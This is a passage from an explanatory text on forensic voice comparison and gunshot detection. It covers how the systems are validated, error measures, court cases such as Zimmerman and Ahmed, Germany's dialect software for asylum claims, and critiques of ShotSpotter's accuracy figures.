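The last check is whether the ratio in the case falls within or close to the range of ratios produced in the validation. If the validation produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, and comparing the two recordings in the case gives 10,000, something has probably gone wrong. The test speakers may have come from the wrong population, or the test conditions may have been unlike those of the case. The validation supports a ratio inside the range, and one just outside it is reasonable. Hale's ratio of 100 would pass in this example because it is at the top of the range.

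### Results on telephone speech

Between 2016 and 2019, the journal *Speech Communication* published validations of several voice comparison systems, including Batvox, Nuance Forensics, VOCALISE and Phonexia. The validations all used the same dataset, forensic_eval_01, which reproduced the conditions of a real case. The questioned recordings were 46-second landline calls with other people talking in the background, and the known recordings were 126-second interviews in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. Recordings of 61 Australian men provided 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs. The best system, a version of Phonexia, had a Cllr of 0.208.

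An open-code system that uses x-vectors, the speaker embeddings described earlier, later equaled that result. Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) then validated it for a new case in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*. The disputed voice was an Australian woman's, recorded on mobile phone calls to call centers. The known recordings had passed through one set of codecs, and the questioned recordings had passed through either that set or one of two others.

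To imitate these conditions, the researchers passed clean recordings of telephone conversations through simulated phone lines and the same codecs. They tested men's voices first so they could improve the system without tuning it to the women's recordings reserved for the final test. The final test had 108 same-speaker pairs and 11,556 different-speaker pairs for each condition. The table gives the lowest and highest Cllr across the three sets of codecs.

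| Speech in the questioned recording | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.330–0.376 | 0.374–0.456 |
| 15 seconds | 0.133–0.208 | 0.276–0.311 |
| 30 seconds | 0.085–0.097 | 0.122–0.150 |
| 90 seconds | 0.054–0.084 | 0.081–0.095 |

The duration of speech mattered much more than the codec. Most of the improvement came in the first 30 seconds, and there was almost none after 90. Recordings with matching codecs did not consistently do better than the others. Even with 5 seconds of speech, the system was well calibrated and the validation supported likelihood ratios in the hundreds. With 30 seconds or more, it supported ratios in the thousands for the same speaker and in the tens of thousands for different speakers.

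Results were consistently worse for women. Weber and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the training data, the larger number of women in the test, or a real difference between men's and women's voices. Whatever the cause, a laboratory should not rely on a validation that tested only men's voices to compare women's voices.

These figures would be too optimistic for Hale. The recordings in the call-center case had almost no background noise, and the examiners had removed any raised, distorted or agitated speech. On the noisier forensic_eval_01 recordings, the same system had a Cllr of 0.208 with 46-second calls, compared with 0.057 to 0.118 for men with 45 seconds of speech in the cleaner conditions. The developers also ran the validations themselves, but they published the test recordings, so others can repeat the work.

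### The system against human listeners

In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded a voice comparison expert because it considered jurors "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices themselves. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption by comparing individual listeners with the system that Weber and colleagues had validated.

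The researchers recruited 53 Australians, 61 North Americans and 55 Spanish speakers online. All 169 had a university degree, since they were meant to stand in for judges. Each person heard 61 pairs of clips from forensic_eval_01, with each clip lasting about 15 seconds. For each pair, they stated how many times more likely the voices' properties were if the same man had spoken in both clips than if two different men had, or the reverse.

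The system had a Cllr of 0.42 on these short clips. The best of the 169 listeners had 0.51, and 104 scored 1 or worse, so their answers were on average no more useful than no answer. Familiarity helped, as three-quarters of the Spanish speakers scored 1 or worse, compared with just over half of the Australians and North Americans.

Part of this gap comes from listeners choosing poor numbers, which Cllr penalizes, rather than from poor hearing. One listener answered 100 almost every time and scored 2.29. But when the researchers counted only whether each answer favored the correct conclusion, regardless of its size, the system was right for 87% of the pairs, and no listener did as well.

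Another 57 North Americans heard the clips and also saw the system's ratio for each pair. They did much better than people who only listened, but none had a better Cllr than the system alone. Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely exclusively on a validated system. That is reasonable advice for weighing the evidence, but it goes too far if it means nobody should listen. A listener can catch mislabeled files and stretches of another person's speech, which the experiment did not include.

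The study has other limits. Judges might take more care than paid volunteers working at home. The listeners also had no training, and trained phoneticians may do better. In older tests that the paper reviews, forensic practitioners matched or beat the automatic systems of the time. The voices were unfamiliar, so the results do not show how well a mother recognizes her son. One of the researchers, Geoffrey Stewart Morrison, directs a company that charges clients for forensic work, and he and several colleagues helped develop the system. Independent replication would therefore be valuable, though the gap is large enough to cast serious doubt on whether untrained people can compare voices by ear.

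### Different languages, short clips and raised voices

*Experiments with Two Forensic Automatic Speaker Comparison Systems Using Reference Populations* (van der Vloed, Jessen and Gfroerer, 2017) reports that likelihood ratios were generally higher when the reference population spoke a different language from the suspect and the perpetrator. A laboratory that compares two Turkish recordings against a Dutch reference population may therefore overstate the evidence against the suspect.

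The languages in the system's training data also matter. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025) found that, for languages absent from the training data, the scores of different-speaker pairs depended on how similar the two languages were. The system may therefore score two different speakers as more alike partly because they share a language it was not trained on.

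Comparing a person's speech in one language with speech in another is harder still. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026), written for a competition between research teams, calls this an open problem. For that competition, *Simple Language Normalization Wins* reports stable improvements from a fairly simple correction, but clear room for further progress. This difficulty does not rule out a comparison across languages, but it means that the tests must pair speech in the same two languages as the case.

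Peter Milne and colleagues at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police measured the effects of language and recording equipment together. In their IAFPA abstract, they report that scores were highest for microphone recordings, followed by telephones, hidden bugs and cellphones, and that scores dropped when one recording was in English and the other in French. They also made a synthetic version of each recording with a voice-cloning program. The clones reproduced most of these patterns but varied less than real speech. Clones could help a laboratory explore which mismatches matter, but validating a system on clones alone would probably make it look better than it is.

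Short recordings remain difficult for newer systems. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) reports that short recordings often produce unreliable embeddings, which lead to more errors. *DAME* (2026) describes a training method that reduced errors on short clips and preserved performance on full-length ones. A laboratory that installs such an improvement needs to validate the changed system again.

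Emotional speech is a bigger gap, because the recordings in a criminal case may contain threats, panic or shouting. The examiners in the call-center case left such speech out of their validation, so the results do not show how well the system handles it. Whispering is one of the most damaging mismatches, and an unusually high pitch also causes problems. If the kidnapper shouts and Hale speaks calmly in his interview, each test pair should include one shouted and one calm recording. Without such pairs, the examiner cannot know how often the system treats a change in one speaker's mood as a difference between speakers, or overstates the similarity between two angry men's voices.

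### Laboratory standards and accreditation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the general international standard for testing laboratories. It requires competent staff, impartial work, suitable equipment, secure handling of test items and records that allow someone to repeat the work. A laboratory must validate, as thoroughly as the application requires, any method that it has developed, modified or used outside its intended scope. It must also monitor its results, for example by taking part in proficiency tests, and deal with any errors it finds. An accreditation body checks compliance. Because the standard covers many kinds of testing, it sets no maximum Cllr or minimum number of speakers for validating voice comparison.

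ISO 21043 is specific to forensic science and covers the work from collecting items through analysis and interpretation to reporting. Under the standard, experts should interpret findings in light of competing hypotheses and make their reasoning transparent. Cenceschi and colleagues point out that it allows experts to express a likelihood ratio in words without a statistical model. An expert can therefore follow ISO 21043 without meeting the recommendations of the 2021 consensus, which apply to numerical systems.

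In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code has had legal force since October 2023. For the activities it covers, a laboratory must define what a method's users need, set acceptance criteria before testing, and record whether the method met them. Many of these activities also require accreditation, and experts must declare whether their work complied with the code. A breach does not automatically exclude the evidence, but a court may take it into account. The code's requirements vary by activity, so lawyers need to check how the current version deals with voice comparison.

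Accreditation covers only the methods listed in a laboratory's schedule. A laboratory may be accredited to extract data from phones but not to compare voices. Even if voice comparison is on the schedule, the laboratory may never have tested its system on 15 seconds of speech recorded beside a busy road.

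## Voice identification that failed

Courts and agencies have repeatedly received voice identifications that nobody had tested in conditions like those of the case. The failures below resulted from faults in the method, data, claim or procedure, and often in more than one of these.

### Voiceprints and *United States v. Angleton*

A spectrogram is a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and darker marks show more energy. In a voiceprint comparison, the examiner printed spectrograms of the same words from the questioned and known recordings and looked for similar shapes, usually while also listening to the recordings. But the shapes depend heavily on the word. The dark bands for "money" follow a broadly similar path whoever says it, and they shift when the same person says it again in a hurry or on another phone. The examiner had to judge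 by eye which similarities came from the speaker, with no data on how many other people shared them.

Courts still often admitted voiceprint testimony. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) cites a list of published US rulings on voice comparison from 1967 to 1999, in which courts admitted the testimony 22 times and excluded it 15 times. Courts applying Frye always excluded voiceprints when they defined the relevant field broadly and always admitted them when they defined it narrowly. Morrison and Thompson compare the narrow definition to asking astrologers whether they accept astrology.

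The FBI stopped offering voiceprints in court after a 1979 report by the National Research Council. According to Hirotaka Nakasone, a senior scientist at the FBI's laboratory, the Bureau kept using them in investigations for about three more decades, until 2011.

In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), the defense offered voiceprint evidence, which a federal judge in Texas excluded after an extensive Daubert hearing. The judge found that scientists did not widely accept the technique and that its error rates were "unknown and vary widely depending on the conditions". The existing error rates, including Tosi's laboratory figures, did not show how often an examiner would err on recordings like Angleton's. As of 2017, Morrison and Thompson knew of no later reported case in which voiceprint evidence had survived a Daubert challenge.

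In *State v. Forty* (2009), Vermont's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a voiceprint because the examiner had not followed the standards of a practitioners' group. Morrison and Thompson call it absurd to imply that two more words of speech would have made the testimony acceptable. The standards covered how to prepare a comparison, but following them did not make the method accurate.

### The screams in *State v. Zimmerman*

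In February 2012, George Zimmerman shot and killed Trayvon Martin in Florida and said he had acted in self-defense. An emergency call from a nearby house picked up someone screaming for help just before the shot. The recording would support Zimmerman's account if the voice was his, and the prosecution's if it was Martin's.

Newspapers hired the two experts the prosecution later relied on. According to *Disturbing and Ridiculous Expertise* (2013), a post on a forensic science law blog, the *Orlando Sentinel* hired Tom Owen, who ruled out Zimmerman based partly on voice recognition software. The *Washington Post* hired Alan Reich, who concluded that Martin was yelling "I'm begging you" and "stop". The experts had a recording of Zimmerman's voice from his call to a non-emergency police line.

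Defense experts answered that there was too little audio to tell who was screaming, according to the California radio station KALW (2013). An examiner cannot solve that problem by repeating a short clip until it reaches the software's minimum length, because repetition adds no information about the speaker. For example, three seconds of screaming produce about 300 sets of measurements. Playing the clip five times produces 1,500, as many as 15 seconds of speech would, but only 300 are different. Their average and spread stay the same, so an x-vector system would produce practically the same embedding.

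A longer recording would not have fixed the other mismatch, between a scream and a calm phone call, which is likely to lower the score even if the same man produced both. Suppose that, when compared against the call, Zimmerman's own screams would score as low as the disputed ones 90% of the time, and Martin's 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favor of Martin would then be 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. This is almost worthless as evidence, so an expert would be wrong to rule out Zimmerman because of the low score.

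The hearing lasted three weeks. Defense witnesses, including specialists from the FBI and the National Security Agency, attacked the experts' methods, according to Marquette University Law School's *Who Screamed?* (2013). On June 22, 2013, Judge Debra Nelson excluded both experts in a 12-page ruling under Frye, the test Florida then used. She found that competent experts did not generally accept the techniques. They had good reason not to, since she also found no evidence that the techniques had been "tested and found reliable," as quoted in HeraldNet's *Zimmerman judge*.

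Legal Insurrection's *Zimmerman Trial* (2013) reports that her order still allowed the parties to play the call and to bring witnesses who knew either voice. That evidence was weak too. Martin's father had at first told the police that the voice was not his son's. At the trial, Zimmerman's mother and Martin's mother each testified that the screams were her own son's. The judge was right to exclude the experts, but nobody could reliably tell the jury from the recording who was screaming.

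### An automatic system in *United States v. Ahmed*

Two years later, federal prosecutors in New York offered a newer kind of evidence to show that Yusuf, a defendant in a terrorism case, was the speaker in three recordings linked to terrorist activity. Their expert had used listening, acoustic measurement and Batvox 4.1, a commercial system that calculates likelihood ratios. Identity Week's *US prosecutors want voice biometrics for terror case* quotes court papers in which prosecutors wrote that they knew of no federal ruling on the technique, but that police used it regularly and parties had offered it in many European courts. The defense called the technique "not ready for prime time".

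Morrison and Thompson's article is the main published analysis of the April 2015 Daubert hearing. Morrison was probably not a neutral observer. According to a biographical note from NIST, the US standards agency, he advised defense counsel that year in a federal hearing on the prosecution's voice comparison evidence, apparently this one. However, the article's strongest criticisms are based on numbers and testimony from the expert's own report and the hearing transcript.

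The questioned recordings were two poor-quality mobile calls and an internet video of a man with a bandana over his mouth. The expert compared each with five phone recordings of Yusuf. He translated the ratios that Batvox calculated into words rather than reporting the numbers. He combined them with his other findings and placed his conclusion on a nine-level scale, on which +4 is the strongest support for the speaker being the same.

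| Questioned recording | Speech | Batvox likelihood ratio | Expert's description of the Batvox result | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, first run | 54 seconds | 35 | "support" | |
| Video, second run | 54 seconds | 158 | "extremely strong support" | +3 |
| Longer call | 82 seconds | 42 | "support" | +2 |
| Shorter call | 35 seconds | 0.3 | "no support" | 0 |

On the expert's scale, "extremely strong support" meant a ratio of at least 1 million. If the other evidence had put the odds that Yusuf was the speaker at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 1 million would have raised the probability to 99.9%, but a ratio of 158 would have raised it to only about 14%.

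The expert argued that an experienced analyst can judge a ratio from mismatched recordings better than the software can. This argument has some force, since noise and mismatch do distort the software's output. But nobody had measured whether his corrections made the output more accurate. He said he had worked on 350 to 400 cases, and he knew of no blind test in which he had received his results. His adjustments also all favored the prosecution. He raised every ratio that supported its case, and he discounted the one that slightly favored Yusuf because the recording was poor.

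The reference data did not match the relevant population either. The expert defined that population as young Somali men from the Stockholm area who spoke fluent Swedish. He gave Batvox about 11,000 phone calls as reference data and estimated that 10 to 20 of them came from Somali Swedish speakers. Batvox then selected the 45 recordings most similar to Yusuf's voice. Even if it had selected all 20, more than half of the sample would have come from outside that population. The software could therefore have counted Yusuf's Somali accent as evidence against him.

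To show that Batvox had been validated, the prosecution cited published studies and the system's ranking in a 2012 NIST evaluation. But the manufacturer had entered a research system in that evaluation, not the commercial version the expert used. NIST also warned against treating the evaluation as a forensic test or using it to choose products. Some of the studies tested other systems, and in Morrison and Thompson's view, none used speakers and recordings similar enough to those in the case. The prosecution also listed 55 organizations that owned Batvox, but ownership doesn't show that a system is accurate. The FBI was among its users but had a policy of not testifying about voice comparison in court.

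Before the second run on the video, the expert added recordings meant to correct for differences in recording conditions, and the ratio rose from 35 to 158. The correction may well have been an improvement, and he disclosed both results. Morrison and Thompson accept that he acted in good faith, but he should have chosen the correction before the first run.

Soon after the hearing, the prosecution offered a plea bargain that the defense considered favorable, and the case ended without a ruling on Batvox. *Ahmed* is therefore not a precedent for or against automatic voice comparison. Nobody can know how the judge would have ruled, though some people might read the offer as a sign that the prosecution expected to lose the Daubert hearing.

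### Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Germany uses related software, known as DIAS, to check where asylum seekers come from. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research traces its introduction in 2017 to the large number of asylum seekers in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. The applicant describes a picture over a telephone for about two minutes, and the software gives a percentage for each language or dialect, such as 73% Levantine Arabic and 7% Kurdish. The federal migration office, the BAMF, puts the result in the applicant's file.

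The figures come mostly from government replies to questions in parliament. According to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022), the software recognized about 80% of Arabic dialect samples correctly until 2020 and about 85% after retraining. The rates were lower for languages added more recently: 73% for Dari and Persian and 78% for Pashto. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2023) puts the Arabic rate at 87%. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, reports that Tobias Bocklet, a researcher who works with the project, put the software's rate at 86% and that of human experts at just under 77%.

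Even if the software beats the experts, an accuracy of 87% is little guide to how many accusations of lying are wrong. In the first half of 2023, the BAMF used the software 22,947 times, and 19% of the reports did not support the applicant's account. Suppose the software is right 87% of the time for truthful and untruthful applicants alike, and that everyone who lies claims a region with a different dialect. For 19% of reports to be unsupportive, about 81 of every 1,000 applicants would have to be lying and 919 telling the truth. The software would contradict 71 of those lying and 119 of those telling the truth, so about 63% of the people it contradicted would be truthful. If its accuracy in actual interviews were 82%, that share would be about 93%. These are rough estimates, but the BAMF publishes nothing better. The government says that no "error rate" exists because the result is only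 an indication.

Results also varied widely by nationality. In the first half of 2022, reports did not support the claims of 3% of Moroccans and 4% of Algerians, but 29% of Syrians, 71% of Sudanese and 72% of Yemenis. The software had models for Maghrebi, Levantine, Iraqi, Gulf and Egyptian Arabic, but none specifically for Sudanese or Yemeni speech, which may explain part of the gap. The samples may also be very small. The Yemeni figure could represent 13 people out of 18, and it was only 9% in 2021. The Syrian figure may instead reflect false claims, because Syrians had a good chance of protection, which gave more people a reason to pose as Syrian. Nobody can separate false claims from software errors without knowing who told the truth.

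Nicolas Chevreux, an asylum adviser whose clients are mostly Afghans, told Mrkaja that some analyses even listed Vietnamese. According to the 2022 reply, Vietnamese is one of 19 background languages that the manufacturer supplied to help the software tell its main languages apart. The software can therefore assign some probability to Vietnamese, which may explain these results.

A better model would not solve the most serious problem, which is that dialects cross national borders. People in the Syrian city of Daraa speak like people across the border in Jordan. At the time of Mrkaja's report, that border separated applicants who received refugee status from applicants whose country Germany considered safe. Even a perfect dialect recognizer could not tell them apart. Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplied most of the training data, adds that many people speak several varieties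 and mix them. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* reports that critics have called inferring nationality from an accent "essentialist pseudoscience". That label goes too far if it means that speech carries no information about origin, but it is fair when an officer treats a dialect as proof of nationality.

The government replies that the result has no evidential value and only helps officers ask better questions. That limit is sensible, but it depends on officers understanding how weak the indication is. Mrkaja reports that published training documents contain no instructions for interpreting the results. An applicant can explain a discrepancy at the interview, and in exceptional cases the BAMF can order a separate language analysis from a new recording. The BAMF did not answer when Mrkaja asked whether a refugee could challenge a result. Verfassungsblog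 (2026), a legal blog, still cites DIAS as a prominent example of migration technology and warns that the lack of information about such systems makes them difficult to challenge.

### Why mistakes may go unseen

A wrong voice identification can easily stay hidden. Police who use a score only as a lead may never mention it in court, and the FBI used automatic systems only for leads when Nakasone described its practice. A plea can also end the inquiry. If Yusuf's case had settled a month earlier, no hearing would have been held to compare the ratio of 158 with "extremely strong support".

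Courts also rarely have an independent way to find out who spoke. DNA from a crime scene can clear someone years after a conviction, but it cannot usually identify the voice on a phone call. Someone would have to find the caller's phone, or the caller would have to confess. In asylum cases, a truthful applicant whom an officer disbelieves may have no document that could prove the software wrong, and this lack of documents is often why the BAMF used the software.

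A method is sometimes tested long after a court has heard evidence based on it. *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach* (2017) describes a 2012 case in New South Wales in which a court heard voice comparison evidence without any demonstration that the method worked. The researchers published their test, run under similar conditions, five years later. Such delays are one reason that a lack of known misidentifications by today's software would be weak evidence that it makes few.

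### What each failure shows to be necessary

- *Angleton* shows the need for an error rate measured on recordings like those in the case, and for judgment by scientists who do not depend on the method for their living.
- *Zimmerman* shows that an examiner needs enough original speech, produced in a similar way in both recordings. If the only questioned material is a few seconds of screaming, the examiner should decline to compare the voices.
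- *Ahmed* shows the need for reference speakers from the population the expert names, an analysis fixed in advance, and a test of any adjustment the expert makes to the software's ratio.
- The German system shows that an agency needs separate error rates for each dialect, measured on people whose origin it has confirmed by other means. Officers need to know those rates, and applicants need a practical way to get a second analysis.

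## Gunshot detection as evidence

In *Ahmed*, an expert used his judgment to adjust the output of voice comparison software, and nobody had tested his adjustments. Gunshot detection raises a similar problem, because employees of the company that runs the system decide whether a sound was gunfire and may later move its location on the map. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, whose maker renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a critical article by the forensic science chief at the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, reports that 150 US cities have the system and that more than 200 criminal trials have included evidence from it.

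A ShotSpotter report can contain four claims: that a sound was gunfire, where it came from, when it happened, and how many shots there were. It may be right about the location and wrong about the number of shots. A court therefore needs to know which claim matters in the case and how well anyone has tested that claim.

### From a bang to an alert

A Florida appeals judge, Levine (2023), in *J.A.R., a Child v. State of Florida*, gives a clear description of the system, based on the testimony of a company employee. Each sensor contains a microphone, a processor that stores audio, a GPS receiver and a cellular radio. The GPS signal gives the sensor's position and keeps its clock accurate to the millisecond. An alert then takes five steps:

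1. Sensors record the arrival time of any sudden sound, which might be a gunshot, a clap, a barking dog or a jackhammer.
2. If at least three sensors pick up the sound, they pass their data to a central server, which calculates where it came from.
3. Software on the server classifies the sound as likely gunfire or something else.
4. An employee in a review center listens to the audio, looks at the waveform, and decides within 60 seconds whether it was gunfire.
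5. If the reviewer decides that it was, police officers receive a map location, a shot count and an audio clip on their phones or computers.

In *People v. Hardy* (2021), the California Court of Appeal summarized testimony from an earlier Nebraska case about Omaha's gunshot detection system, which had about 80 sensors spaced roughly 400 to 500 meters apart. The company's witness testified that reviewers had to identify 80% of 500 audio clips correctly in performance testing. A reviewer could therefore pass with 100 wrong answers, and a court would also want to know how often the reviewer mistook other noises for gunfire.

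Reviewers also listen for sounds that give context, such as screeching tires. That makes sense when they are deciding whether to send a patrol car, but it means the label "gunfire" may depend partly on sounds other than the suspected shot.

Police or prosecutors can later ask for a detailed forensic report. An employee then reviews the stored audio again, without the 60-second limit, and may change the classification, the location or the number of shots. Several court disputes have been about this manual reprocessing.

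### How the system calculates a location

Sound travels at about 343 meters per second in air at 20°C. The system does not know when somebody fired the gun, only when each sensor picked up the sound, so it works with differences in arrival time:

difference in distance = 343 × difference in arrival time

If sensor B picks up a bang 0.29 seconds after sensor A, the source was about 100 meters farther from B than from A. All points that fit this description lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the source is where the two curves cross. Engineers call this method multilateration.

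Suppose three sensors stand at three corners of a square with 500-meter sides. A is in the southwest corner, B in the southeast and C in the northwest. Somebody fires a gun 150 meters east and 200 meters north of A. The shot is 250 meters from A, 403 from B and 335 from C, so its sound reaches B 0.446 seconds and C 0.249 seconds after it reaches A.

A 10-millisecond timing error at B changes the calculated difference in distance by 343 × 0.010, or about 3.4 meters, which moves the calculated location by only about 2.4 meters in this layout. Cold air has a similarly small effect. Sound travels at about 331 meters per second at the freezing point, so a calculation that still used 343 would misstate these distance differences by 3 to 6 meters.

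Echoes can cause much larger errors. Suppose a building blocks the direct path to B, and B picks up only a reflection that has traveled 100 meters farther. The sound arrives 100 ÷ 343, or about 0.29, seconds late. The two curves still cross, but about 75 meters west of the gun, which is three times the 25-meter radius within which the company says it can locate gunfire.

With only three sensors, the arrival times would not reveal this mistake, because two time differences are just enough to fix a point on a map. A fourth sensor provides a check. The sound would reach one in the northeast corner about a quarter of a second earlier than it would from the wrong location. A forensic report should therefore list the arrival time at every sensor and show how well the final location fits each one. A good fit at many sensors is strong evidence of where a sound came from, but not of what made it,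 since a firework set off in the same place would produce the same arrival times.

### What the accuracy figures measure

ShotSpotter usually cites an accuracy rate of 97%. One source is Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the consulting firm prepared for the company. A later edition, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, gives rates between 97.42% and 97.82% for each of the four years. The calculation relies on customers to report possible errors, so in effect an alert counts as correct unless a police department reports that it was wrong.

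Police departments cannot report errors they don't know about. An officer who finds an empty street cannot tell whether the bang was a firework or a shot from someone who has since left, and has little reason to complain either way. If 300 of 1,000 alerts were really fireworks and police reported 25 of those as errors, the calculated accuracy would be 97.5%, although only 70% of the alerts were right. If the system misses a shot, there is no alert to complain about, and the police may never learn of the shot unless a witness calls or a victim turns up.

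Edgeworth recognized this problem, tested whether differences in how actively customers report errors had distorted the rate, and concluded that the results were robust. The check helps find customers who report less than others, but it cannot reveal errors that no customer could notice.

Other figures concern detection. The company guarantees that the system captures 80% of detectable events within 25 meters of the actual shooting, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Lee Manuel Rios* (2025). Mazzone's *When Technology Testifies* (2025), in the Boston Bar Journal, quotes the same passage as 85%. Under New York's contract, the expected detection rate is 90% for outdoor gunfire from weapons above .25 caliber, according to *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*, a report from ASIS, an association of security professionals.

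These undertakings cover misses and wrong locations but not false alarms, so a system that sent an alert for every loud bang could satisfy them. They are also limited to "detectable" gunfire, which the company's witness in the Nebraska case said excludes shots masked by a silencer or other noise. In *Rios*, a company employee accepted that the guarantee was only a statement of policy. Paul Greene, the company's forensic services manager, had testified in a California case in 2017 that nobody outside the company had validated it.

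City auditors assess gunshot alerts by what officers found when they arrived. Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021 and reported that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) examined whether police had confirmed that a shooting took place. In New Orleans, the advocacy group Innocence & Justice Louisiana analyzed 1,010 incidents from a pilot between June 2025 and February 2026, on which officers spent an estimated 932 hours, or about 55 minutes each (Hoodline, 2026). New Orleans police told the City Council in March 2026 that they would not recommend a long-term contract, citing the budget and doubts about how much the system added to 911 calls.

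| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Economics, 2019–2022 | 97.4–97.8% | Results that no customer successfully disputed |
| Company guarantee | 80% or 85% | Detectable gunfire reported within 25 meters |
| New York police contract | 90% | Outdoor gunfire above .25 caliber reported within 25 meters |
| Chicago's inspector general, 2021 | 9.1% | Alerts after which police recorded evidence of a gun crime |
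| New York City Comptroller, 2024 | 8–20% | Alerts that police confirmed as shootings |
| New Orleans analysis, 2025–2026 | 24.3% | Incidents that led to a formal police report |

None of these figures is the share of alerts that were really gunfire, which is what a juror would most like to know.

### Why an unconfirmed alert may still be right

According to the New York City Comptroller, police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 to be unfounded (5%), and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were gunfire. If their findings were correct, between 13% and 95% of the alerts were gunfire. CBS News' *ShotSpotter technology sends NYPD after false alarms 87% of the time* counts the undetermined alerts as false alarms, along with the unfounded ones.

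Real gunfire often leaves nothing for an officer to find. A revolver keeps its spent casings, a shooter can pick up the casings that other guns eject, and a bullet may land far away. Even when the location is correct, police have to search a circle 50 meters across, often in the dark. In *Commonwealth v. Weeden*, a Pennsylvania case discussed below, officers found no physical evidence of gunfire at the alert's location. They might have left the alert unconfirmed if two women had not driven to a police station in a car with bullet holes in it.

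To estimate how many alerts are real, an auditor needs to know how often police find evidence after shootings that certainly happened:

share of alerts that are real = share confirmed ÷ share of real shootings that police can confirm

If police confirm 13% of alerts and can confirm 40% of real shootings, about 33% of alerts are real. If they can confirm only 15% of real shootings, about 87% of alerts are real. Both estimates assume that police never confirm a false alert. The share of real shootings that police can confirm is unknown, which explains much of the disagreement between the company and its critics.

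Comparing alerts with 911 calls would help, but cities often lack the records to do so. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* reports that the North Carolina city's data did not include comparable outcomes for 911 calls without an alert. The evaluation found that alerts without a 911 call led to fewer investigative results, especially when they involved only a few rounds or "probable gunfire". A court should therefore be more careful with a single-shot alert that nobody called about than with a long burst that several neighbors reported.

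The company replied to Chicago's inspector general that the report did not reflect badly on its accuracy, which it again put at 97% based on customer feedback. The company is right that the 9.1% figure doesn't measure accuracy, but customer feedback doesn't measure it well either. Edgeworth's 2022 audit also cites a Brookings report's finding that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported to police, which would explain why so many alerts have no matching 911 call. But that figure comes from comparing ShotSpotter detections with 911 calls, so it assumes that the detections were real.

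The company also says its alerts save lives. It reports that in Oakland in 2020, they reached the authorities before any 911 call for 123 shooting victims, 101 of whom survived. That is a good argument for sending an ambulance in response to an alert, even if many other alerts are wrong, but it doesn't show how reliable a particular alert is as evidence in a trial.

A controlled test could settle much of this. Technicians would fire live rounds and set off fireworks at surveyed points, on quiet and busy nights, without telling the reviewers. They could measure false alarms, misses, location errors and wrong shot counts separately. Researchers have fired test shots near earlier versions of the system, but the sensors, software and reviewers have changed since. The audits in Chicago, New York and New Orleans relied on police records, not test shots. The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults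 of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026) reports that a recent University of Chicago study did not look at gunshots. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 and has been planning its own test of gunshot detection technology. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026) reports that the city is changing the plan.

### Corroboration and proof of an element

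An element of a crime is a fact that the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt to convict someone of it. Mazzone distinguishes cases in which ShotSpotter evidence proves an element from those in which it only corroborates other evidence. The standard Massachusetts jury instruction makes the same distinction for digital evidence. If the evidence proves an element, the prosecution must show beyond a reasonable doubt that it is authentic. Otherwise, the prosecution need only show that it is "more likely than not" authentic. In *State v. Thornton* (2020), a Louisiana appeals court let a non-expert investigator explain ShotSpotter evidence because the prosecution had not used it as direct proof of an element.

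There is also a good statistical reason for the distinction. Suppose a witness says that somebody fired a gun outside a house at about 7:40 p.m., and the system had already sent an alert for that spot at that time. Suppose also that the system covers 30 square kilometers and sends 10 false alerts a day, spread evenly. The chance that a false alert would fall within 100 meters of the house in a given 10-minute period is about 1 in 14,000. If the system detects 80% of real shots, the alert has a likelihood ratio of about 11,000 in favor of the witness's account over nothing having happened there.

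Even a system with many false alarms can therefore strongly corroborate an independent witness. An alert would be weaker evidence at places and times with more false alarms, such as near a building site or on the Fourth of July. It would be much weaker if the defense agreed that there was a bang but said it was a firework, because the alert's value would then depend on how well the system distinguishes gunshots from fireworks.

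Now suppose everyone agrees there was a shooting, and the dispute is whether the gunman fired six shots or seven. The system reports seven. Suppose it does so for 80% of seven-shot bursts, but also for 10% of six-shot bursts because an echo sounds like an extra shot. The likelihood ratio is then only 8. These hypothetical numbers illustrate how the same system can provide strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another.

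Police need less than this to act. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that gunshot detection alerts combined with other factors can justify an arrest (Hall, 2026, *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*).

### Alerts as supporting evidence in *J.A.R.* and *Weeden*

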